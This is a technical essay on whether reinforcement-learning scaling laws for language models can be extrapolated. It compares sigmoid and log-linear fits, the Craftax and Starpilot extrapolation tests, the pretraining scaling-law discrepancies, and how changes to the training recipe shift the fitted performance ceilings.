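The same number of operations can also cost more in RL than in pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that RL gets 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15–35% for pretraining, because generating answers uses the hardware less efficiently. At the middle of both ranges, RL costs twice as much per operation. RL could therefore cost as much as pretraining, and no longer be cheap to scale up, while using only half as many operations.

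Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 and then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. On a test where scores are in the middle of the range, Ord's slope would then predict a gain of about nine percentage points a year from RL compute alone.

### The forecast and the gains of 2026

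Progress did not slow in the year after Ord's essay, so his secondary expectation of a slowdown has so far been wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

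There is a reasonable case that post-training drove the gains up to late 2025. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that RL and other post-training produced 18 months of improvement. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit this account. Epoch AI also found that progress on its capability index nearly doubled in speed, but it dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. RL may therefore not have been the only cause, so the gains alone don't show that RL compute kept improving models at a better rate than Ord thought.

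The base models also changed in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a pretraining loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models, with a steep fall in 2026. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He also reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Ord had written that pretraining had stalled, but on these figures it recovered within about a year.

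Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and that the test set was small. Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubted this. Mowshowitz also objected that a lower loss and better mathematics could coincide without one causing the other, since everything else was improving too. The same objection applies to crediting RL with the improvement in mathematics. Pachocki's article does not separate the effects of the base model and RL, because it does not compare the new base model with and without additional RL compute.

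METR offers a third explanation, attributing most of the acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to AI systems doing AI research. That research could improve pretraining, RL recipes and environments at once. Kaplan's compute figure is also evidence against the idea that higher spending alone explains the acceleration, because most of the 2026 Claude models used less training compute than the largest runs of early 2025, which Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP.

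The gains of 2026 are therefore weak evidence on whether the o1 slope still holds. They do show a problem with using the slope to forecast progress, because Ord's estimate covers only the contribution of RL compute, and other sources of improvement turned out to be large. His cost arithmetic holds up better because it doesn't depend on the slope. A developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining must still spend 5.5 times as much on training overall to increase RL compute tenfold. A larger pretraining run lowers RL's share of the total and makes the next increase look cheap again, but only because the developer has already paid for the larger run.

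## The case that no fitted law holds beyond its own setting

Khatri et al. and Ord disagree about how much models will gain from more RL compute, but both treat a trend fitted to past runs as a guide to later ones. A more sceptical view is that RL has no general scaling law, only curves that describe particular combinations of model, data and recipe.

In principle, a fitted law may fail outside its own setting because in RL a model learns from its own attempts, so the training data change as the model changes. Pretraining text exists before training starts, and the model's mistakes don't affect what it trains on next. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ray Interference* that an incompetent agent generates little data worth learning from. Zheng and colleagues infer that RL may obey different laws from pretraining. They add that designers often choose rewards ad hoc, whereas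 the cross-entropy loss has a basis in information theory.

This removes one reason for expecting RL curves to be as regular as pretraining curves. It doesn't prove that they are irregular, since a process that takes its own output as input can still be smooth. Experiments are needed to find out whether RL curves are regular.

### Forecasts for two video games

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticise earlier RL studies for fitting laws without testing them on larger runs. They published such a test in October 2026, using small neural networks trained from scratch to play Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter, and Craftax, a more open-ended game with several levels.

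They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 arithmetic operations and fitted power laws to the results. They then used those settings to train networks of different sizes at each budget, ten times each, to find the best size. Laws fitted to runs of up to 10^17 operations predicted the best size and the performance at 10^18. A final run at 10^19 used the size and settings that the laws predicted would be best.

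They measured performance with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every trained agent played the same 1,024 instances of the game, and in each one the agent with the higher score counted as the winner. The win rates determine the ratings, with a random player set at zero. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Game | Compute (operations) | Extrapolation ratio | Predicted Elo | Achieved Elo | Error in win rate (percentage points) |
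|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 10 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 10 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 100 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 100 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 |

An error of 11 points means an agent with the predicted rating would beat the actual agent in about 61% of games instead of 50%. This error is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation.

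However, the hundredfold forecasts were too high in both games, and the misses are large compared with the gain from the last tenfold increase. The Craftax law predicts 224 more points for each tenfold increase in compute, but networks of the recommended size gained only about 123 between 10^18 and 10^19 operations. In Starpilot they gained about 210 of the predicted 241. The line may be starting to bend, although one budget at the far end isn't enough to establish that.

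The choice of Elo was essential, because when Zheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to the average game score, it extrapolated poorly in Starpilot and didn't even fit the smaller runs in Craftax. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, had already explained why Starpilot scores rise unevenly with skill. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Elo avoids this problem, but it only ranks agents against each other, so a forecast of 200 more Elo points doesn't show which tasks the next agent will be able to do.

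### A smaller network overtakes a larger one

In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the better of two network sizes changed twice as compute increased. The larger network did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller one at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one again by 10^15. Researchers usually expect the best network size to grow steadily with compute.

They trace this to the game's first level. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the door to the next level, but on the first, the door to the "dungeon" below is always open, so fighting is optional, though still rewarded. Fighting is also easier to learn than reaching the door, which lies inside a mountain. Up to 10^14 operations, agents of both sizes mostly got better at fighting. By 3 × 10^14, they had learned to enter the dungeon and had begun to avoid fights. Because the new skill replaced the old one,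 the network could reuse its capacity and didn't need to be larger. A smaller network also gets more practice for the same compute, so it pulled ahead.

Zheng and colleagues call this a conjecture. The success rates for the two skills changed as the conjecture predicts, but they did not test whether the reversal also occurs with a different learning algorithm. They also left the 10^14 runs out of the Craftax fits for learning rate and batch size, and started their fits for network size and Elo at 10^15. The accurate Craftax forecasts therefore come from the range above the reversal. Someone with data only up to 3 × 10^14 would have seen the smaller network take the lead, with no sign that it would soon lose it.

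They argue from this that arbitrary RL environments need not obey a scaling law. The rules of Craftax caused one skill to displace another, and a different game could produce a similar swap at any level of compute. A smooth curve below that point would not reveal the coming change. This is a strong argument that fitted laws aren't guaranteed to hold, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. Their own laws predicted well in both games, including the one with the reversal.

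*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that Elo rose with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, with similar exponents. Hilton and colleagues found power laws in every environment they tried, but the constants differed enormously and had to be measured again for each task. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times more training on the strategy game Dota 2 than on recognising handwritten digits.

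### Why one skill can hold back another

Zheng and colleagues connect the Craftax reversal to ray interference, a problem that Schaul and colleagues identified in 2019. It can occur only when the learner generates its own training data and different skills share parameters in such a way that improving one can make another worse.

Their simplest example has two situations, each with one correct action. Let p be the probability that the learner picks the correct action in one of them. If a teacher supplies the correct action, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to 1 − p. In RL it is proportional to p(1 − p), because the learner has to find the correct action before it can be rewarded. When p is 1%, the RL signal is a hundred times weaker than the signal from a teacher.

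The skill that starts ahead therefore gets larger updates, which push the other skill further down. By the time the learner has nearly mastered the first skill and begins to improve at the second, it is very bad at the second, so its overall performance plateaus until the second skill recovers. In simulations with eight competing skills, each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The effect went away when Schaul and colleagues gave each skill its own network or replaced RL with supervised learning.

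A plateau of this kind can look like a ceiling. A sigmoid fitted to the run up to that point would underestimate A, even though it could fit the data very well. But Schaul and colleagues stress that many deep RL systems show no plateaus, even in complex domains, perhaps because common stabilising techniques happen to prevent them.

### Evidence of interference in language models

RL fine-tuning meets the second condition by design. In GRPO, the learning signal also weakens when success is rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to learning.

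Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested whether training on easy problems hinders learning on hard ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 mathematics problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts, with and without 256 easier problems mixed in. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but pass@32 then plateaued below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone, so comparing the early curves would have led to the wrong choice of mixture. Progress improved when the researchers showed the model the opening of a human-written solution for some of its attempts, so the plateau was not a fixed limit of the model.

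Interference can also make two measures of the same run move in opposite directions. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose throughout training, while pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps. They attribute this to the model concentrating on problems it could already solve, at the expense of others. A law fitted to pass@1 would not have revealed the decline in pass@256.

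On some tasks, the success rate jumps suddenly during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes long periods of almost no success followed by an abrupt rise, in two model families and on tasks that included programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such jumps occur in a simplified setting with problems of different lengths, because the model gets almost no useful signal until it can sometimes complete a longer solution correctly. A curve fitted to the flat period could not predict when the jump would come.

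These results are compatible with the smooth curves that Khatri and colleagues found by averaging over 1,000 held-out problems. If the model learns different problems at different times, many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. The average is a less reliable guide for a test on which most of the remaining problems depend on the same skill the model lacks.

### Two pretraining laws that disagreed

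Even in pretraining, where the data don't depend on the model, an influential law was a poor guide outside its setting. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Under that law, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* put the exponent at about 0.5, which means the model and the text should each grow about 3.2 times. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the model grows about 830 times under the first law and 100 times under the second.

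Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tests than the earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong by not matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

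In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found that this explained little of the gap. They reproduced the older result and then changed the set-up one step at a time. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | R² |
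|---|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Compute of the model's last layer included | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Warm-up period shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.994 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.999 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.998 |

The first and last exponents lead to very different advice, but both lines fit equally well. The close fit therefore did not show that the exponent partly depended on how the researchers counted compute and trained their small models.

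Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a related conclusion by simulation. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and restricted model sizes to those in the older study. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. A power law approximated the true relationship well at those sizes, although the relationship was not itself a power law.

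Fitting a law to a narrow set of runs can also make it predict poorly outside them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines laws fitted only to models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. At other ratios, the average R² was 0.50 for Kaplan and colleagues' formula and 0.78 for Hoffmann and colleagues'.

This history also counts against the sceptics. Once Porian and colleagues had corrected the set-up, the exponent was near 0.5 on both datasets, so the conflict did not mean that pretraining had no law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that several groups have confirmed that model and data should grow roughly equally, though the best ratio between them depends on data quality. The conflicts between RL laws might also have correctable causes. But explaining the pretraining conflict took about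 two years, and Porian and colleagues alone analysed more than 900 runs.

### How far these lessons apply to language models

The numbers from the games don't apply to pretrained models. The largest DeepMind runs used ten million times less compute than a training run of 10^26 operations, and their agents started with no skills. A pretrained model already solves many problems some of the time, so it stays out of the region where the RL signal almost disappears.

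The data also change less in RL on mathematics problems than in RL on a game. A language model that fails one problem still gets the next, whereas a Craftax agent that never enters the dungeon never practises anything inside it. RL for agents that use tools over many steps is closer to Craftax, because early actions determine what the model encounters later.

Success rates are also easier to work with than Starpilot scores. In CoinRun, a game the agent either wins or loses, Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes approximately followed a power law. Ten times more compute cut this ratio by a factor of about 2.5 in the easy version and 3 in the hard one. Scores on open-ended tasks without a pass mark are still arbitrary, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo to compare language-model agents on them.

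The most direct test of what transfers between language models is *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026). They used about 120,000 GPU-hours of RL on three models and several sets of mathematics problems to find out how many answers per problem a developer should generate. In one model, the best number rose with compute and then levelled off, for both easy and hard problems. Larger numbers also worked better at high compute in the other two models. But where the best number levelled off depended on the model and the problems. For one model, it was 512 answers with 6,000 training problems and 256 with 500.

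This is evidence against the most extreme sceptical view, that nothing learned in one regime helps in another. It supports the narrower claim that a forecaster can reasonably expect a familiar pattern to reappear in a new regime, but needs new measurements to know where the curve will flatten. The results from games and pretraining also fit this claim.

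## How the choice of curve changes the forecast

Measurements from a run whose curve has not yet flattened usually fit more than one formula. The sigmoid and log-linear laws then give nearly the same forecast for twice the compute, but very different forecasts for a hundred times the compute.

### The straight line inside the sigmoid

Let x = B ln(C/C_mid), where ln is the natural logarithm. The sigmoid law then becomes

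R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the ordinary logistic curve, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. Close to the midpoint, where x = 0, the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−x)) equals 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 and so on. Keeping only the first two terms gives a straight line:

R ≈ (R0 + A)/2 + [(A − R0)B/4] ln(C/C_mid)

The slope is (A − R0)B/4 per unit of natural log compute, or 2.3 times that per tenfold increase. The curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten at the midpoint, so its expansion there has no x² term and the line stays close to the curve over a wider range than most tangents would.

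In the invented example (R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1, C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours), the slope is 0.10 per unit of natural log, or 0.23 per tenfold increase. A forecaster who fitted each law to measurements near 10,000 GPU-hours would get these predictions:

| Compute relative to the midpoint | GPU-hours | Line | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 times | 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
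| 10 times | 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 100 times | 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The line crosses the sigmoid's ceiling at e^(2/B) times the midpoint compute, which is 7.4 times in this example and would be 2.7 times if B were 2. The line passes 100% at about 400 times the midpoint compute.

The slope also depends on where in the run it is measured. When the model has made a share q of its total gain, the sigmoid's slope is (A − R0)B q(1 − q), which at q = 0.9 is only 36% of its value at the midpoint. Two runs with different slopes may therefore be at different points on similar curves. If Ord is right that OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts show the middle of an S-curve, the slopes on those charts are close to the steepest part of the curve.

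### A test on two runs

Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen3 runs, so the laws' forecasts can be compared directly on the later steps, which nearly doubled the compute. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. The tests were MATH500 and two years of the AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding and ACPBench for planning.

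The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line. The run with added code levelled off. On MATH500, the AIME, ACPBench and the average of the tests, the sigmoid tracked that run's later scores better, while the line overshot them by a growing amount. Cheng and colleagues attribute the less reliable predictions for coding and planning to training noise.

How well each law fitted the first 200 steps did not indicate which would predict later scores better. In the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid had the higher R² on four of the five tests, but the later scores followed the line. On ACPBench in the mixed run, the line fitted slightly better (0.934 against 0.926), but the sigmoid's forecast was better.

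The next table uses the published coefficients to show how far apart the forecasts were. It compares the maximum gain the sigmoid predicts after step 200, even with unlimited compute, with the gain the line predicts from one doubling of compute.

| Run and test | Score at step 200 (%) | Fitted ceiling (%) | Most the sigmoid can add (points) | Line's gain from a doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
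| Mathematics only, AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics only, AIME 2025 | 25.2 | 26.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| With code, AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| With code, AIME 2025 | 31.4 | 35.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

In the mathematics-only run, the line and the sigmoid give forecasts for twice the compute that differ by only two or three points. Each AIME score comes from 32 attempts at 30 problems, so chance can shift it by about 1.5 points. The line's success there is therefore weak evidence that the curve was straight. The 2024 AIME in the mixed run was a stronger test, because the line predicted a gain of more than six points and the sigmoid predicted almost none.

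Adding code may not have changed the scaling law, even though the curves have different shapes. The mixed run had gained far more on the 2024 AIME by step 200, so it may have been further along its curve. The difference could also be due to chance, because Cheng and colleagues report only one run of each mixture.

### Why both formulas fit

Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model of RL, which they built to explain why training improves some tasks and harms others. In this model, the system first picks a strategy, such as an exhaustive search, and then writes an answer. Training raises u, the probability of picking a valid strategy (one that can lead to a correct answer), at a rate proportional to [u(1 − u)]². One factor of u(1 − u) reflects the learning signal, which is weak when success is rare or nearly certain. The other arises because a given change in the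 model's parameters has less effect on a probability close to 0 or 1.

Progress in u is therefore slow, then fast, then slow again. The theorem shows that the resulting curve is close to a sigmoid in log compute over a limited range, though not exactly one. For u between a and b, one can choose constants for either formula so that its largest error is at most proportional to (b − a)². Halving the range cuts this bound to about a quarter.

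Cheng and colleagues put the bound below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points in u. That seems too optimistic for late in training. In one example from their appendix, u goes from 65% to 95%, and the bound is 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line. The sigmoid has the smaller bound in most of their other examples.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- There is only one training problem, and every test problem is similar enough to benefit from training on it.
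- After an initial period, the model no longer gets better at carrying out a strategy, so all further progress comes from choosing valid strategies more often.
- At the start of that later period, all valid strategies for the training problem are equally likely, and so are all invalid ones.
- Training does not change how well the model carries out a given strategy on the test problems.
- Learning proceeds in very small steps, with almost no penalty for moving away from the original model, and training time stands in for compute.

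Real runs use thousands of problems, and their answers often grow longer, so compute is not proportional to training time. But even if every assumption held, the result would be of limited use to forecasters. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range, so many other learning processes would also pass this test. The theorem adds explicit bounds, but they apply only inside the range of the fit. In the proof, the fitted upper level need not equal the score that training would eventually reach. Cheng and colleagues write that longer-range forecasts "require separate validation".

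### Why early data say little about the ceiling

Well below the midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately

R ≈ R0 + (A − R0)(C/C_mid)^B

Measurements from this stretch can determine B and the ratio (A − R0)/C_mid^B, but not A and C_mid separately. If B is 1, doubling both the total gain, A − R0, and C_mid leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

The problem persists up to the midpoint. A second sigmoid with the same starting rate as the invented example, but with A = 0.80, B = 0.88 and C_mid = 21,500, stays within about 0.3 percentage points of it between 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours. That gap is about as large as the sampling error of one measurement on the held-out set that Khatri and colleagues used, with 16,000 attempts. At 100,000 GPU-hours, however, the first curve reaches 0.56 and the second 0.68, with the straight line between them at 0.63. Choosing a sigmoid at this stage therefore doesn't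 remove much of the uncertainty.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data on an S-curve carry information about growth but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. They simulated a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1 and sampled five slightly noisy points before its midpoint. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, and individual estimates varied much more than these averages.

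*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same pattern for logistic growth. The confidence region for the ceiling was extremely wide when the data covered only the early and middle stages.

Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow identically until they reach half their ceiling, so even perfect measurements before that point can't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Fitting a logistic curve to such data still gives a definite number, but it comes from the assumed formula, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". Similarly, in *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) could not forecast an epidemic's turning point with certainty, even from error-free synthetic data.

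RL forecasters have an advantage over epidemiologists because a success rate can't exceed 1 and they can measure the starting rate directly. Even so, some of Cheng and colleagues' fitted ceilings are barely informative. In the mathematics-only run, the ceilings for MATH500 and LiveCodeBench both reached the imposed limit of 1.0. The fitted midpoint was near the end of the data for MATH500 and beyond a million GPU-hours for LiveCodeBench.

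In the mixed run, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model had scored 36.7% at step 200, so the GPU-hours fit left room for about 12 more points and the training-steps fit for about one. On the other four tests in that run, the two measures gave ceilings within about two points of each other.

The choice of formula can matter even when the data extend well past the midpoint. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, R = A − D/C^B, to the first half of their longest run. Its ceiling was 1.0, while the sigmoid's was 0.645. Starting the fit later lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the sigmoid's unchanged. The run levelled off near 0.65, so the sigmoid was clearly the better choice. The power law gave the right ceiling when fitted to data between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours,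 but by then the run had nearly levelled off.

### Calling the plateau too soon

Sandberg and colleagues also found that sigmoids fitted to data from before the true midpoint tend to err by placing the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect growth to stop abruptly. In RL, the corresponding warning sign is a fitted C_mid near the last measurement.

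A recent example comes from forecasting AI progress over time, a different problem from RL scaling that involves the same curve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured the sigmoid because METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, not to the horizon itself. Ge and colleagues acknowledged this and said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next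 model released departed from their curve.

That miss doesn't show that the exponential is right. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four curves to METR's data, and all four matched the past data about equally well. Models would reach tasks that take a human 125 years by mid-2032 if growth is steadily exponential, and by late 2029 if it accelerates. On the curve that levels off, they would almost never reach even one-month tasks.

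### What repetition and later measurements can repair

Repeating a run shows how much the result varies by chance. Khatri and colleagues' three repeated runs agree closely, which suggests that this variation is small. But they fitted the same formula each time, and if that formula is wrong, repeated runs can agree closely on a wrong ceiling. More data would eventually separate the two invented sigmoids above, provided that the true curve is a sigmoid. It would not separate the curves in Sandberg and colleagues' family, which are identical before the bend.

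Error bars have the same weakness, because they are normally calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct. Khatri and colleagues report a margin of 0.02 on the ceiling, but their sigmoid and power-law estimates from the same data differ by 0.355. In the reanalysis of METR's horizons, steady exponential growth gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years. That interval excludes the central estimate from the accelerating curve, though the data do not favour either curve.

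Checking a formula against withheld later points is a stronger test, since a formula can fit the early data well and still miss them. The withheld points must be at high enough compute that the candidate formulas' predictions differ by more than the noise. In the invented example, the line and the sigmoid differ by about 0.3 points at twice the midpoint compute and by nearly seven at ten times. A test at twice the midpoint compute could not distinguish them, so a good result there would be little evidence for a forecast at ten times.

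Later points are also a weaker test of a forecast once a researcher has used them to choose the formula. Khatri and colleagues say they prefer the sigmoid partly because it extrapolates accurately, so its success on the longest run is not an entirely independent test of that choice. Their results for other model sizes, answer lengths and tasks make it less likely that the sigmoid succeeded by luck.

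A forecaster who can't wait for later data points can at least report every ceiling consistent with the data so far. Khatri and colleagues' search already finds the best curve for each of 71 possible ceilings. Plotting the error of all 71 curves would show whether one ceiling fits clearly better than the rest or a wide range fit almost equally well.

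## What happens when the training recipe changes

Even a well-chosen formula describes only the recipe that produced the data, and developers change their recipes often. If a new recipe reaches the same ceiling with less compute, a forecaster can keep the old curve and rescale its compute axis. If the new recipe has a different ceiling, or breaks down partway through the run, the old curve is of little use.

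Khatri and colleagues tested the parts of ScaleRL by first adding changes one at a time to a simple baseline, and later removing them one at a time from the finished recipe. The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results about which changes affect the performance ceiling.

### The ratio between the new model and the old one

RL code usually updates a model several times on answers that an earlier version generated. To correct for this, the code weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier version. If a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3.

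GRPO clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, to keep a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating an update. Once a token in a good answer passes the upper limit, it stops contributing to the update. This favours tokens that were already likely, since a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before it hits the limit, but one at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. Over many updates, the model's answers can become too similar to each other, a problem researchers call entropy collapse.

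Three newer loss functions handle the ratio differently. DAPO raises only the upper limit, to 1.28 in its original version, so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer and clips that. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the token at the capped weight, so a rare token that suddenly becomes useful still contributes to the update.

Khatri and colleagues found that replacing the DAPO loss in their baseline with either GSPO or CISPO raised the fitted ceiling by a large margin, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit increased its ceiling up to a point and then lowered it, so two developers who both use DAPO could reach different ceilings because of a setting they may never publish. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

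### Rounding errors and outdated answers

The ratio also includes errors unrelated to learning. One program generates the answers and another calculates the updates. Because they round numbers differently, they can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces the problem to BF16, a 16-bit number format that suits pretraining but stores few digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, is eight times more precise.

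When Khatri and colleagues switched only the last layer, which scores every possible next token, to 32-bit precision, the baseline's fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. In *Relax* (2026), better precision mostly saved time. A change from BF16 to FP16 cut the mismatch in a 4-billion-parameter model by a factor of 7.7. The model reached a positive average reward in about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

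The program that generates answers can also fall behind the one that trains the model. In the older setup that Khatri and colleagues tested, the two take turns, and the trainer makes up to eight updates on one large batch of answers. In PipelineRL, which they adopted, the generators run continuously and receive new parameters after every update, even in the middle of an answer. This leaves less hardware idle and keeps the answers closer to what the current model would produce. Khatri and colleagues describe the effect of PipelineRL inconsistently. Their main results show similar ceilings and much better efficiency, and their conference slides list it under efficiency, but they write in an appendix that it changes the ceiling.

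Rounding errors and outdated answers both distort the ratio, but they need different remedies. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a very small model on number puzzles for 40 steps. Test accuracy reached 46.5% when the generator matched the trainer. It was also 46.5% when they ran the generator in 8-bit precision and subtracted the average bias that the mismatch adds at each token. When the generator kept its original parameters for all 40 steps, the same correction gave only 12.2%, and adding the ratio weighting raised this to 32.0%.

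Their explanation is that rounding error stays about the same size throughout a run, but outdated answers bias the next update, which moves the trainer further from the generator and makes the following update worse. These runs are far too short to estimate a ceiling, but they suggest that a correction which works on one training system may fail on another.

### Recipes that start slowly and finish higher

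Some changes make a recipe look worse for most of the run. Khatri and colleagues tried a larger batch (2,048 answers per update instead of 768) and a higher limit on answer length. Each raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but they also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000.

The next table puts the published constants into the sigmoid formula. It assumes a starting success rate of 0.30 for all three recipes.

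| GPU-hours | Standard recipe | Larger batch | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

At 8,000 GPU-hours the standard recipe leads by about 15 percentage points, but both alternatives overtake it before 40,000. If the starting rate were anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40, the crossovers would fall between roughly 28,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. The alternatives eventually lead by only about three points, and the standard recipe is the better choice for smaller budgets.

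Khatri and colleagues also tested two ways to drop problems that no longer teach the model anything, and each raised the baseline's fitted ceiling. One excluded groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong from the batch average, where they had diluted the other groups. The other permanently removed any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time.

Researchers disagree more about the number of answers per problem. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 while holding the total batch fixed, and concluded that the choice hardly matters. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, and only the run with 8 answers differed from the standard run with 16 by more than their margin of error.

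In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues tested up to 2,048 answers per problem and found a much larger effect. On easier problems, changing the number of answers per problem moved the final score by up to 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for changing the number of problems per batch. The two studies are compatible, because Khatri and colleagues tested only small numbers of answers per problem and suggested that differences might appear in batches of 2,000 or more.

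On hard problems, groups of 512 ended with worse results than smaller ones, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to compute spent on problems the model almost never solved. The best group size also depended on how success was measured. On easy problems, it was larger for getting all four of four attempts right than for getting at least one right, and on hard problems it was smaller.

Even the settings needed for stable training depended on difficulty. On easy problems, a bonus for varied answers and a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented entropy collapse. On hard problems, both terms destabilised training, and the model did better without them. The ranking of two recipes can therefore reverse as problems get harder, even for the same model.

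### Why the ceiling moved in one test and not in the other

When Khatri and colleagues reversed the choices in ScaleRL one at a time, the fitted ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other. Going back to the DAPO loss or to lower precision in the last layer barely lowered the ceiling, even though the DAPO loss had limited the baseline's performance.

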